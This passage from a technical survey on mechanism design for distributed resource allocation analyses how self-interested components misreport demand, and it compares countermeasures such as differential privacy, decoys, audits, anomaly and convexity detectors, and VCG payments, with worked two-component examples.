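$$\mathbb{E}[\text{utility when lying}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{utility when honest}] + \alpha(2e^{\varepsilon}-1) + \delta M,$$

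where utility is value minus payment and $M$ is a bound on any component's value and payment. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 1.105, so a lie can raise expected utility by at most about 10.5%, plus $1.21\alpha$ and $\delta M$. The bound holds whatever the other components report. It requires that values are bounded and that every component can choose to take nothing and pay nothing. Components may lie about their values and limits but not about how much of the resource an allocation uses, unless the coordinator can verify and charge for their true use.

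In the two-component example, a share $z$ is worth $1-(1-z)^2$ more than getting nothing. Component 1's utility is therefore 1/4 when honest and 1/3 with its best steady misreport, a 33% increase. If honest utility stayed at 1/4, a privacy parameter of 0.1 would limit the increase to about 0.026 instead of 0.083, ignoring the additive terms.

### Why two components are too few

The guarantee applies to every component, so it also limits how much the price can respond to honest needs. Ignoring $\delta$, the probability of any particular price can rise by at most 10.5% when one component changes its report, and by at most 22% when both do. So if neither component wanted any of the resource, the price would still be almost as likely to come out near 1. With 100 components, the probability can rise by a factor of up to about 22,000 when all of them change their reports, so the price can still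 reflect total demand.

The size of the noise leads to the same conclusion. Because one component can change total demand by a full unit, the standard formula that Hsu and colleagues use requires noise with a standard deviation of about 31 to publish excess demand once with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The total capacity is only 1. If the coordinator used a step size of 1/2 and kept the price between 0 and 2, the noise would push the price to one of those limits in about 95% of rounds. Honest components would then request either 2 units in total or none, more or less at random. Averaging over more rounds doesn't solve the problem, because each round reveals a little more about component 1, so each needs more noise.

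With many components, the same noise matters less. The proven bound on total overuse is of order $k\sigma/\varepsilon$ times logarithmic terms, where $k$ is the number of shared resources and $\sigma$ is the most that one component can change demand. The number of components affects only the logarithmic terms. For one resource, with $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the main term is 10 units, which is ten times a capacity of 1 shared by two components but 2% of a capacity of 500 shared by 1,000.

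However, the omitted factors are large. With the proof's constants, and with $\delta = 0.01$ and a 5% chance of failure, the upper bound on overuse falls to about 1% of capacity only when there are around 100 million components. Step 3 can add further overuse, and can add more as $\alpha$ gets smaller. Constants like these are often loose, so the procedure may do much better in practice.

In the smooth example with 1,000 identical components, the best steady misreport would save only about 0.00000025 even without noise. The privacy bound is more useful where nobody has worked out such a formula, since it covers several resources and any concave values. *Near Optimal Jointly Private Packing Algorithms via Dual Multiplicative Weight Update* (2019) gives a similar guarantee for a noisy rule that multiplies prices instead of adding a fixed amount to them.

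### When components can respond to the noisy prices

Components submit their data only once in the procedure of Hsu and colleagues, so they can't react to prices along the way. A coordinator that allocates in every round faces a harder problem. In *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, Huang, Liu and Wang (2018) consider a seller that sets each day's price from earlier bids. A bidder that wouldn't buy at today's price loses nothing by bidding even lower, and doing so may reduce future prices. If bidders look ahead in this way, the seller's price may end up close to zero.

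Differential privacy isn't enough here because it limits the effect of one bid only when the other bids stay the same. In a repeated auction, today's bid changes tomorrow's price, and tomorrow's bidders respond to that price. Huang and colleagues use noise with a slightly stronger guarantee and set the price at random on a few days so that large lies are costly. Ignoring constants, the seller's loss over $T$ days is at most of order $T^{3/4}$, or about 3% of the maximum possible revenue when $T$ is a million.

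This result holds only if each bidder takes part in at most a small fraction of the days or bidders are impatient. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no algorithm can give a useful guarantee if neither condition holds. They also assume that bidders see nothing of the days they miss. In the two-component example, component 1 takes part in every round and sees every price, so their guarantee doesn't apply if it is also patient.

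### Uncertainty about which lie pays

Another approach is to leave a component unsure whether it should overstate or understate. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) points out that most manipulations are risky for an agent that doesn't know the others' reports. It calls a manipulation safe if it sometimes helps the agent and never harms it, and measures how many other agents' reports an agent must know to have a safe manipulation.

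Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026), in *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, try to create this uncertainty. In their model, agents in a network divide their effort among several activities. Each agent has a private cost of effort and benefits from its neighbours' effort. A planner sets one price per activity, the same for all agents. The price is a reward, so agents want it to be high. The planner wants to maximise total welfare minus a penalty for moving far from the initial prices.

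In each round, the planner picks an agent at random and follows two random paths through the network from it. It asks that agent and those at the ends of the paths for information based on their costs, then adjusts the prices by a small step. Claiming a higher cost has two opposing effects. It makes the agent look less responsive to the price, which lowers the reward, but it also makes the agent appear to benefit more from its neighbours, which raises it. If the agent claims $\rho$ times its true cost, its expected gain is proportional, for small steps, to

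$$(\rho-1)\Big(c-\frac{1}{\rho}\Big),$$

where $c$ depends on how well connected the agents along the two paths are. The polled agent doesn't know $c$. The planner sends it several summaries of the paths and reveals that one is genuine, without identifying which. The others are decoys. The table shows the gains for two values of $c$, close to those in the largest experiment.

| | Agent doubles its cost | Agent halves its cost |
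|---|---|---|
| $c$ close to 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| $c = 2.5$ | +2 | −0.25 |

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the agent knows its own cost and the permitted range of reports, and it can lie only by scaling its cost up or down. Either lie could leave it worse off than honesty. The agent assumes that the agents at the ends of the paths have, on average, the same preferences as it does. It assigns no probabilities to the summaries and picks the report with the best worst-case gain over honesty. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the decoys are far enough apart, this report differs from the truth by an amount that shrinks with the step size.

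In simulations with 1,000 such agents, practically all of them misreported when there were no decoys. Random decoys made 50 to 59% truthful, and designed decoys made all of them truthful. Because the simulations built in the assumption about attitudes, these results confirm only the calculation. Truthfulness didn't always make the price more accurate. With the strongest network effects and the most similar agents, the average price error was 8.9% with designed decoys, 8.6% with none and 5.0% with random ones.

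A second experiment used a co-authorship network of 317,080 researchers and varied the weight agents gave to the worst case relative to the best. The designed decoys eliminated lying when the worst case had a weight of at least 0.8. The threshold is the same in the table, where both lies break even at 0.8. An agent that thinks the two values of $c$ are equally likely would expect to gain 0.75 by doubling its cost.

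Even an agent that cares only about the worst case may still gain by randomising. If it doubles its cost with probability 1/3 and halves it otherwise, the formula above gives an expected gain of 0.5 whatever the value of $c$. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) proves a related result, that a contract designer gains nothing from ambiguity once the agent can randomise its actions. The co-authorship experiment couldn't reveal this weakness, because each agent had only one profitable direction for each activity. An agent that the planner polls often might also learn which values of $c$ are typical, although the planner in that experiment polled each agent fewer than twice on average.

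### Hiding whether the coordinator will charge

In the two-component example, component 1 can predict that requesting less will lower the price, whatever component 2's demand curve is, as long as it slopes downwards. Requesting 0.04 less than the honest share saves money if the price falls by more than about 0.09 per unit of reduction, and in the example it falls by 2.

The coordinator could create doubt by secretly deciding whether to charge and revealing its decision only after the reports are final. Component 1 gains from understating its demand if it has to pay and from overstating it if it doesn't. The following calculation assumes that component 2 follows its usual demand rule.

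| Steady report of component 1 | Gain over honesty if it pays | Gain over honesty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | +0.083 | −0.194 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.25 | +0.25 |

A component that guards against doing worse than it would by reporting honestly would report 1/2. Tossing a coin between reports wouldn't help it, because its costs curve upwards. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), users who know only a set of possible rules instead prepare for the worst outcome itself. If component 1 did the same, it would report 1/3, because its worst outcome is always having to pay.

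A component that minimises its expected cost would also report 1/2 if it thought the two cases equally likely, but about 0.38 if it thought it had an 80% chance of paying. Over many runs it would learn how often the coordinator charges. If the coordinator charged half the time, the component would still report 1/2, and the coordinator could get the same report without secrecy by always charging half the price.

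## Audits and statistical detection

A coordinator can also look for manipulation directly and punish it. It can verify what a component did, for example by metering its actual use or recomputing a step it was supposed to carry out. It can also rely on inference, using only the messages that components already send and flagging those that look unusual. Verification usually takes more resources, but it can prove a specific breach, whereas an unusual message may have an innocent cause.

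### What each check can observe

Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that a manipulation-proof procedure needs components to reveal their preferences truthfully and to carry out the computation faithfully. Recomputing a step tests only the computation. Suppose each component declares its cost function at the start, and the coordinator later uses that declaration to recompute one of the component's steps. Component 1 can declare a cost of $(z-\tfrac{2}{3})^2$, report 1/3 at a price of 2/3, and pass the check. If the system's designers built the component and can inspect its real objective, they can see that its true cost is $(z-1)^2$ and that it should have reported 2/3 at that price.

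| Check | What the coordinator learns | Component that reports 0 and uses 1 | Component that reports 1/3 and uses 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metering | Actual use | Caught | Passes |
| Recomputing a step from a declared cost | Whether reports follow from the declaration | Passes if the declaration is false | Passes if the declaration is false |
| Establishing the true cost | What the component should have reported | Caught | Caught |
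| Inference from messages | Whether reports look unusual | Caught only if its reports stand out | Caught only if its reports stand out |

### When a penalty deters

Suppose the coordinator audits a component with probability $p$ and charges a penalty $F$ if it finds a breach. If the breach gains the component $G$, the penalty deters it when

$$pF > G.$$

The component that reports 0 and uses a full unit lowers its net cost from 3/4 to 0. If the coordinator audits 10% of the time, deterring this requires a penalty above 7.5, which is 15 times the honest bill of 1/2.

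Charging the component for its hidden use would be a much weaker penalty. The false report has driven the price to 0, so charging the announced price would recover nothing. Charging the price under honest reporting, which is 1, would deter the component only if the coordinator audited more than three-quarters of the time.

Component 1 can also misreport without hiding its use, by reporting 1/3 and using 1/3, at a net cost of 2/3. With 10% audits, it prefers this to hidden use once the penalty exceeds 6.67. So as the penalty rises, component 1 switches to this steady misreport before hidden use stops being profitable. Raising the penalty further doesn't make it honest, because its metered use matches its report and the coordinator has no breach to punish.

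A meter can't provide evidence of component 1's true cost. If the coordinator could establish that cost, a penalty above 0.83 with a 10% chance of audit would be enough to deter the steady misreport, because the gain is only 1/12.

### Looking for unusual influence

Perez-Diaz and colleagues designed a detector that infers manipulation by electric-vehicle aggregators from their messages. Because each aggregator also proposes schedules for its rivals, the messages show how strongly it influences them. Honest aggregators with overlapping needs should influence one another about equally, so one that pushes a rival out of the cheap hours should stand out.

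The detector compares the first two rounds. For each pair, it measures the distance between the schedule that aggregator $j$ first proposed for itself and the one that aggregator $i$ proposes for $j$ in the next round:

$$d_{ij} = \big\|E^{(i),j}_{1} - E^{(j),j}_{0}\big\|.$$

These distances form the difference matrix. Its diagonal entries show how much each aggregator changed its own schedule. Large fleets produce large distances even when everyone is honest, so Perez-Diaz and colleagues rescale the entries:

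$$\bar d_{ij} = d_{ij}\,\frac{\sqrt{h_i}}{\text{size}_i + \text{size}_j},$$

where an aggregator's size is the total energy it first proposed for itself, and $h_i$ is its share of the sum of all sizes. They chose this formula because it worked best in simulations at flattening the entries of honest aggregators, not because a theory predicted it.

The detector then takes the median of the off-diagonal entries and finds the entry farthest from it. It does the same for the diagonal and keeps whichever entry is farther from its median. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the detector accuses the aggregator whose influence the entry measures. Suppose there are three aggregators, five of the six off-diagonal entries are 0.2, and the sixth is 0.5. The sixth entry lies 0.3 from the median, so any threshold below 0.3 leads to an accusation.

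Perez-Diaz and colleagues tested this on the Shift, Proportional and Freeze attacks described earlier, using every day of November 2016. With three to seven aggregators of equal size, the detector classified all or nearly all aggregators correctly for most attacks. The benchmark, which calls every aggregator honest, has an accuracy of 67% with three aggregators and 86% with seven if every run contains one attacker. Strong attacks were easier to detect than weak ones. Shift was the hardest to detect, and the detector never reached perfect accuracy against it.

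These scores depend on the threshold, which a coordinator would have to choose before knowing who is cheating. If the threshold is too low, the detector flags honest aggregators, and if it is too high, the detector flags nobody.

Unequal sizes made detection much harder. In one test the attacker had 450,000 cars and its two rivals 150,000 each; in another the attacker and one rival had 150,000 each, and the target had 450,000. The detector still beat the benchmark in most cases and was sometimes perfect against strong attacks. Against some weak attacks it did about as well as calling everyone honest, because the rescaling hadn't removed all the effects of size.

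The detector's assumptions also exclude some obvious manipulations. Perez-Diaz and colleagues assume that each aggregator is truthful about its own schedule, which rules out an aggregator that consistently misstates its own needs. They also assume that manipulation starts in the second round, so this matrix would not reveal an attacker that waited until the third, although the coordinator could repeat the comparison in later rounds.

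### Framing an honest aggregator

Perez-Diaz and colleagues also tested an attack designed to get a rival punished. The attacker proposes a schedule for its target that is unusually close to the one the target last proposed for itself. The attacker then appears to have too little influence on the target, which makes the target's influence look too large by comparison. If the coordinator bans suspected cheats for the day, the attacker faces less competition.

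The attack usually failed, and the detector flagged the attacker instead. An unusually small entry is also far from the median, and it measures the attacker's own influence.

The exception was the test with a small attacker and a large target, where the detector flagged the target in up to 80% of runs when the attack was weak and the threshold low. But it flagged the same aggregator even more often when nobody was cheating, because the aggregator's size made it stand out. The framing attempt sometimes caused the detector to flag the attacker instead. A higher threshold eliminated these false positives, but the detector then missed more weak attacks.

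These results therefore give more reason to worry about ordinary false accusations than about successful framing. Perez-Diaz and colleagues expect framing to work better against a detector that can accuse several aggregators at once, because accusing the attacker would no longer protect the target.

### Checking for convexity

Another approach is to test whether a component that reports honestly could have produced its reports under any cost function. *Cybersecurity in Distributed and Fully-Decentralized Optimization* (Munsing and Moura, 2018) develops such a test for ADMM, assuming only that the component's private cost is convex.

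An honest component's reply reveals the slope of its cost at the amount it reports. In the two-component example, that slope is minus the price. The change in slope between two reports, divided by the change in the reports, estimates how the cost curves. An honest component reports 1 at a price of 0 and 0.75 at a price of 0.5, which gives

$$\frac{-0.5 - 0}{0.75 - 1} = 2,$$

the true second derivative of $(z-1)^2$. Suppose the component then reports 0.8 at a price of 0.75 instead of the honest 0.625. The estimated curvature between the last two rounds is −0.25/0.05, or −5. A convex cost can't have negative curvature, so the coordinator flags the component. With a single resource, this is the same test as the pairwise consistency rule, but the coordinator uses it to accuse a component instead of to reject its report.

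With several quantities, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian. The coordinator estimates it from the differences between several rounds of reports and checks that it has no negative eigenvalue, which would mean the cost curves downwards in some direction. For $n$ quantities this takes at least $n+2$ rounds. When three electric-vehicle aggregators each propose a 24-hour schedule for all three, they exchange 72 quantities, so testing all 72 would take at least 74 rounds, more than the 50 that Perez-Diaz and colleagues allowed.

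Munsing and Moura tested the method on random problems with quadratic costs. Their attacker randomly raised or lowered each number it sent by 10% in every round to stop the process from converging. Across 10,000 problems, honest runs converged in a median of 63 rounds, while 86% of attacked runs had not converged after 300. The detector caught 479 of 500 attacks and raised no false alarms in 500 honest runs.

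Those results depended on which rounds the detector compared. When it used the most recent rounds, 17% of honest runs triggered an alarm. Reports barely change as a process converges, so rounding errors can dominate the differences between them. Spacing the compared rounds evenly over the run fixed this.

The test misses two kinds of deviation. The first is noise too small to make the estimated cost non-convex, though noise that small often can't prevent convergence either. The second, more serious kind is a false cost function that is still convex. For example, component 1 can imitate $(z-\tfrac{2}{3})^2$, which has the same curvature of 2 as its true cost. Munsing and Moura leave this case to incentive design. The convexity check therefore protects more against sabotage than against a component that wants to save money.

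### Few audits and no payments

A coordinator that can establish a component's true value may need very few audits, even if it can't charge fines. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that gives one indivisible resource to one of $K$ agents in each of $T$ rounds. Each agent's value for the resource varies from round to round between 0 and 1, and the planner doesn't know how the values are distributed. After an allocation, the planner can pay for an audit that reveals the winner's true value. It can't take the resource back, so its only punishment is to exclude the agent from all future rounds.

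The deterrence condition still applies, with the loss of future allocations as the penalty. An agent can gain at most 1 by lying in a single round. If it expects to gain $V$ from all later rounds, an audit probability of at least $1/V$ makes honesty the better choice.

The simplest mechanism audits every winner with the same probability $p$. In any equilibrium, the total value lost by giving the resource to the wrong agent is at most $K(K-1)/p$, and the planner expects to make $pT$ audits. With $K = 2$ agents, $T = 10{,}000$ rounds and $p = 0.1$, the loss is at most 20 and the planner makes about 1,000 audits. A fixed rate audits more than necessary early on, when agents have a lot to lose, and too little near the end, when they have little left to lose.

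The improved mechanism, AdaAudit, therefore raises the audit probability as the end approaches. With 10,000 rounds left, an agent that expects to gain 0.3 per round has 3,000 at stake, so auditing one win in 3,000 would deter it. With 100 rounds left, the planner has to audit one in 30. In the last few rounds, even auditing every win may not deter the agent, but the planner then catches it the first time it wins by lying, which limits the damage.

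To set these probabilities, the planner must estimate how often each agent would win if everyone were honest, and agents could distort that estimate. Dai and colleagues let any agent flag an estimate as wrong. If the planner overestimates how often an agent would win, it audits that agent too rarely, and rivals who would lose out have a reason to object. If it underestimates, it audits the agent too often, and the agent has a reason to object. The planner audits every win by an agent while it is forming that agent's estimate.

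An equilibrium then exists in which the total loss is at most $K^2$, however long the process runs, and the expected number of audits is of order $K^3\log T/c$, where at least one agent always values the resource at $c$ or more. The following figures come from a direct calculation for two equally matched agents with $c = 0.5$ and accurate estimates. They exclude the audits the planner makes while forming its estimates.

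| Rounds | Expected audits under AdaAudit | Limit on loss under AdaAudit | Limit on loss with the same number of audits at a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 470 | 4 | About 43 |
| 1,000,000 | About 840 | 4 | About 2,400 |

Some audits and some loss are unavoidable when exclusion is the only punishment. Dai and colleagues prove that, in some cases, every mechanism loses an amount at least proportional to the number of agents. They also prove that below some constant number of audits, the loss can grow almost as fast as the square root of $T$. Both results hold even if the planner knows how values are distributed.

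AdaAudit's guarantee holds for at least one equilibrium, but others may be worse. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) instead derives audit policies assuming that agents settle on the equilibrium worst for the auditor. It leaves open how to handle a finite number of agents and noisy or partial verification, both of which matter to a coordinator with a few components.

### Exclusion in the two-component example

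AdaAudit can't be applied directly to a coordinator that charges a price. AdaAudit excludes only winners that overstated their value, because without payments a component that understates its value only risks losing the resource. When components are charged a price, they gain by understating, so the coordinator would have to audit for understatement instead.

Suppose it can, and that it allocates in every round and permanently excludes component 1 if an audit reveals a steady misreport. Once prices have settled, component 1 bears a net cost of 3/4 per round if honest, 2/3 if it reports 1/3, and 1 if excluded. Let $w$ again be the weight it gives each round relative to the previous one. By direct calculation, exclusion deters the steady misreport when

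$$p > \frac{1-w}{3w}.$$

The coordinator must audit about 3.7% of rounds if $w = 0.9$, but only 0.34% if $w = 0.99$. A more patient component (one with a higher $w$) is easier to deter by exclusion because it puts more weight on the rounds it would lose, although it is harder to deter by damping.

### False accusations, cost and collusion

Excluding an honest component does more harm than the manipulation. If the coordinator wrongly excludes component 1, component 2 takes the whole unit, and the total resource cost is 1 instead of 1/2 in every later round. This increase of 1/2 is nine times the waste of 1/18 that the steady misreport causes.

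Even audits can produce this result if they are sometimes wrong. Dai and colleagues find that AdaAudit copes well with agents that can shift an audit's result by a limited amount, because every agent exaggerates by that amount and their ranking doesn't change. Random errors are worse because they can lead the planner to exclude honest agents. With such errors, Dai and colleagues' guarantee allows a loss of roughly $\sqrt{T}$ if the error rate is at most $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 1 in 100 for 10,000 rounds and 1 in 1,000 for a million. In the 10,000-round calculation above, if 1% of audits wrongly made an honest winner look like a liar, the planner would almost certainly exclude an honest agent before the end.

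Inference raises the same problem more often, especially when manipulation is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 components inject noise, and the coordinator uses the version of Munsing and Moura's test with a 17% false-alarm rate. If it catches 96% of the attackers, it flags 48 of them along with about 160 honest components, so more than three-quarters of those it flags are innocent. If the coordinator punishes every flagged component, the deterrence condition becomes

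$$(t - f)F > G,$$

where $t$ is the chance of flagging a manipulator and $f$ the chance of flagging an honest component. Honest components pay $fF$ on average, and the necessary penalty grows without limit as $f$ approaches $t$. It is safer to use the flag only to decide whom to audit, but this helps only if the audit can reveal the suspected breach. Metering a component that steadily reports 1/3 would clear it every time.

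Auditing must also cost less than it saves. Preventing the steady misreport saves 1/18 per round in total resource cost, so at the audit rate needed for $w = 0.99$, each audit must cost less than about 16.5, or 33 times the total resource cost of an honest round. At the rate needed for $w = 0.9$, the limit is 1.5. A coordinator that can impose fines could audit less often and raise the fine to compensate, but only up to what the component can pay, and an honest component fined by mistake would then lose more.

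Most of these methods assume that only one component deviates at a time. Perez-Diaz and colleagues justify this limit by arguing that, with a perfect detector, nobody would want to be the first to deviate. Their detector is far from perfect when sizes differ, and the argument doesn't cover aggregators that deviate together. If two of the three aggregators in the earlier illustration each attack both rivals, four of the six off-diagonal entries are 0.5 and the honest aggregator's two are 0.2. The median is then 0.5, so the honest aggregator is the outlier. Letting the detector accuse everyone beyond the threshold wouldn't help, because the two attackers would be exactly at the median.

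The equilibrium behind AdaAudit's guarantee also rules out only deviations by a single agent. A saboteur that didn't care about its own allocations could exploit the flags too. One objection is enough to make the planner continue estimating, so the saboteur could object every time and force the planner to audit nearly every round.

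## Payments that remove the gain from manipulation

An audit can deter a steady misreport only if the coordinator can find out what the component should have reported, but a payment rule can work without that knowledge. In the two-component example, component 1 gains by reporting 1/3 because it pays the final price on every unit, and a smaller request lowers that price. The coordinator can keep the same price updates and change only the payments.

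### Charging for the cost to others

A Groves payment charges each component the total cost the others bear at the final allocation, plus an amount the component can't influence. The component's net cost is then everyone's total cost plus a constant, so it does best when the total is lowest. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, the constant is minus the lowest total cost the others could have reached without the component, so the component pays the cost its presence imposes on them.

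If component 1 took nothing, component 2 would take the whole unit and bear no cost. If component 1 takes $r$, component 2 gets $1-r$ and bears a cost of $r^2$. Component 1 therefore pays $r^2$, which is half of what it would pay at the announced price of $2r$. Its net cost is

$$(1-r)^2 + r^2,$$

which is lowest at $r = 1/2$, the honest share.

| Steady report of component 1 | Cost of going short | Bill at the announced price | Net cost | VCG bill | Net cost |
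|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 1 | 4/9 | 5/9 |

Under the VCG bill, reporting 1/3 raises component 1's net cost by 1/18, the full amount of waste the misreport causes.

Tanaka and colleagues show that this bill equals what component 1 would pay if it bought its share in small slices, each at the price that would clear the market if it stopped there. In the example, that price is $2x$ when component 1 has taken $x$, and adding up the slices from 0 to 1/2 gives 1/4. Ordinary pricing charges the announced price, which is the last slice's price, for every slice, so component 1 gains by stopping early. With ten identical components sharing 5 units, the two bills are close, at 0.472 and 0.5.

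A leading component doesn't have to work out its best report in advance. *A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms* (Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort, 2013) describes one that keeps adjusting its request in whichever direction lowers its own net cost, allowing for the price's response. In the paper's example, which is much like this one, the request ends up at 1/3. Under the VCG bill, the same rule would take it to 1/2.

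The VCG bill also removes the gain from waiting for the last round. Suppose the process always stops after four rounds, and the coordinator then lowers both final requests equally until they fit the capacity. Component 1 requests nothing for three rounds and a full unit in the fourth. Under ordinary pricing this cut its net cost to 1/4, because the price was still zero. Under the VCG bill it pays 1/4 for the 1/2 it gets, whatever the announced price, so its net cost is 1/2, the same as if it had been honest. No other plan can do better, because component 1's net cost equals the total resource cost, which is never below 1/2. But the bill covers only what the coordinator allocates, so the coordinator still needs a meter to detect undeclared use.

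### Why other payments fail

Tanaka and colleagues extend the Groves payment to mechanisms in which components carry out steps of an algorithm instead of declaring their costs. They call the result an indirect Groves mechanism. It has two parts:

- If a component behaves as some honest component could, its bill is the others' costs plus an amount outside its control.
- If it behaves as no honest component could, the coordinator may charge more than this but not less.

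The coordinator can therefore fine a component for breaking a consistency rule, but it can't add a surcharge to a report that is merely suspicious.

Such payments make the algorithm incentive compatible if it minimises total cost and still produces a feasible allocation when one component misbehaves. If a component could lower its net cost by deviating while the others were honest, the total cost would fall below its minimum, which is impossible. Tanaka and colleagues credit this proof to earlier work.

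Their own theorem is the converse. If the possible cost functions include every quadratic one, no other payments make an efficient mechanism incentive compatible. A direct calculation shows why in the two-component example. Suppose component 1's cost is $(z-a)^2$, and the coordinator doesn't know $a$, which may be anything from 0 to 2. The efficient share is $a/2$. If component 1 pays $t(z)$ for a share of $z$, it chooses the share at which

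$$2(a - z) = t'(z).$$

For this to happen at $z = a/2$ for every $a$, the slope $t'(z)$ must equal $2z$. The bill must then be $z^2$ plus a constant, which is the Groves payment. The general theorem also allows costs that curve downwards, which dual decomposition normally excludes, but this calculation doesn't use them.

Tanaka and colleagues cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that without payments, a general decision rule can make honesty optimal only if the rule is trivial, such as one that always follows one participant's wishes. This limit didn't apply to the planner that relied on audits and exclusion, because it could verify values.

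### How much stopping early matters

A price process that stops after finitely many rounds gives only an approximately efficient allocation, so the Groves payments are approximate too. Tanaka and colleagues call a mechanism asymptotically incentive compatible if the most that any component can gain by deviating shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. The coordinator chooses the largest gain it will tolerate, calculates how many rounds will keep gains within that limit, and announces that number in advance.

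The two-component example is too symmetrical to show this, because correcting both final requests equally gives the efficient shares at once. Suppose instead that component 2's cost from a shortage is twice as high, at $2(z-1)^2$, so that the efficient shares are 1/3 and 2/3. With a step size of 1/2 and a starting price of 0, direct calculation shows that a component can gain at most 0.083 if the process stops after one round, 0.005 after four and 0.00002 after ten.

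This argument holds only if the coordinator can correct an infeasible result, and Tanaka and colleagues give an example in which it can't. Several robots have to meet at one point, and a robot that stays still saves its battery if the others come to it. The coordinator can't move the robots together afterwards, so it charges every robot a large fixed amount if, after a set number of rounds, they are farther apart than honest robots could be. No self-interested robot would then hold up the process. But a broken or hostile one could trigger the charge for all the others, just as it could trigger a harsh default for runs that don't converge.

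### A counterexample to always being honest

Under these payments, honesty is a component's best choice if the others are honest. Tanaka and colleagues show that it may not be the best choice if any of them are not, so honesty isn't a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do).

In the counterexample, two components must agree on a single number $z$. Component 1's cost is $(z-1)^2$ and component 2's is $(z-2)^2$, so the efficient number is 1.5. Component 2 responds to each price as though its cost were $(z-3)^2$, but states its true cost when the coordinator calculates the bills.

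If component 1 is honest, the two components settle on 2. Component 1 then bears a cost of 1 and pays component 2's cost, which is 0, for a net cost of 1. Component 1 could instead respond to component 2's misreport by behaving as though its own cost were $z^2$. The agreement then returns to 1.5, where component 1 bears 0.25 and pays 0.25, which halves its net cost to 0.5.

The example depends on component 2 using one function to answer prices and another to state its cost. If it used $(z-3)^2$ for both, component 1 would have a net cost of 2 at the honest outcome and 2.5 at an outcome of 1.5, so honesty would again be its best reply. Zhong and Angeli first assume that each component uses the same cost function, true or false, in every calculation. They prove that honesty is then best whatever functions the others pick, up to a tolerance that shrinks with more rounds.

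### Components that want to harm others

To compute each component's VCG bill, the coordinator must know what the others' costs would have been without that component. Tanaka and colleagues' procedure for $N$ components therefore runs the price process $N+1$ times, once with everyone and once without each component in turn. The run without component 1 affects only component 1's bill, so component 2 can misreport in that run without losing anything.

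Zhong and Angeli study components that misreport their costs because they want to reduce others' payoffs as well as raise their own. Suppose component 2 claims that its cost without component 1 would have been −10, which amounts to a large benefit. Component 1's bill then rises from 1/4 to 10.25. If component 1 can leave, it does better to go without the resource at a cost of 1. Component 2 then takes the whole unit and pays nothing, so its net cost falls from 1/2 to 0.

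Zhong and Angeli prove that this breaks the distributed VCG mechanism completely. If components can use different functions in different runs and none of them randomises, the only equilibria are those in which a single component takes part. The others pay nothing but must accept an outcome that suits only that component.

Their remedy links a component's behaviour in all the runs to its own bill. Each component sends the slope of its claimed cost at every proposal it makes, and the coordinator checks whether a single convex function could have produced all of them. This resembles Munsing and Moura's convexity test, except that it also compares separate runs. If the slopes don't fit, the coordinator calculates the smallest corrections that would make them fit and charges the component

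$$(\text{number of rounds}) \times (\text{size of the inconsistency}) + 1.$$

The added 1 ensures that even a tiny inconsistency costs more than any gain the mechanism tolerates.

The coordinator can't tell from slopes whether a component has added the same amount to its claimed cost everywhere in one run, so it also checks the claimed costs. A convex function never falls below its tangent line. In the two-component example, component 2's cost at half a unit is 1/4 with a slope of −1, so the tangent line reaches −1/4 at a full unit. Component 2's true cost at a full unit is 0, but it can claim as little as −1/4 without a fine. Claiming −1/4 would raise component 1's bill from 1/4 to 1/2, which is what component 1 would pay at the announced price. Component 1's net cost would then be 3/4, so it would still prefer to take part.

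This calculation also shows a possible weakness. Zhong and Angeli assume that each component decides before the run how far to shift its claims, but components state their costs after seeing the allocations. If component 2 waited and always claimed the lowest cost it could, component 1 would in effect pay the announced price again, and its best report would again be 1/3.

The proofs also assume that components avoid any strategy that might trigger the check, so they always put their own payoff ahead of malice. Zhong and Angeli illustrate the mechanism with four electric vehicles that plan a day's charging in hourly steps. Each vehicle did best with its true cost function. One that used different functions in different runs gained nothing, and as one vehicle became more malicious, its own payoff fell faster than the others'. Zhong and Angeli leave for future work the case where a component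 changes its false cost function during a run in response to what it sees.

### Allocating in every round

The mechanisms above allocate once, at the end. If a coordinator allocates in every round, a VCG-style payment can remove the gain from changing today's allocation but not the gain from changing later prices. Dai and colleagues therefore combine payments with two other safeguards:

1. The winner of each round makes the one-round payment described earlier: the shadow cost of its consumption plus the best net report among the others.
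2. The coordinator divides the rounds into blocks, called epochs, and keeps the shadow price fixed within each one. It updates the price between epochs, using the consumption so far.
3. In an epoch of $E$ rounds, each round has a probability of $1/E$ of being an exploration round. The coordinator then picks one agent at random and draws a random price between 0 and 1. If the agent's report is at least that price, it gets the resource and pays the price. Otherwise nobody gets it.

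Freezing the price delays any benefit from a misreport, but it doesn't guarantee that the misreport costs anything now. A slightly false report changes the winner only when the top two net reports are close, and the agent then loses very little. Even a small delayed gain might be worth that. The exploration rounds put a minimum on the loss. If an agent's report is wrong by $\delta$, the random price falls between the report and the true value with probability $\delta$, and the agent then loses $\delta/2$ on average, either by overpaying or by missing a good purchase. With $K$ agents, a misreport in any one round therefore has an expected cost of at least

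$$\frac{\delta^2}{2KE}.$$

Let $w$ again be the weight an agent gives each round relative to the previous one. With $m$ rounds left in the epoch, the bound Haghtalab and colleagues used limits the agent's gain from later prices to $w^m/(1-w)$. Suppose there are five agents, $w = 0.9$, and an epoch lasts 1,000 rounds. An agent that misreports by 0.1 then loses at least one millionth, and its possible gain exceeds this only in about the last 153 rounds of the epoch.

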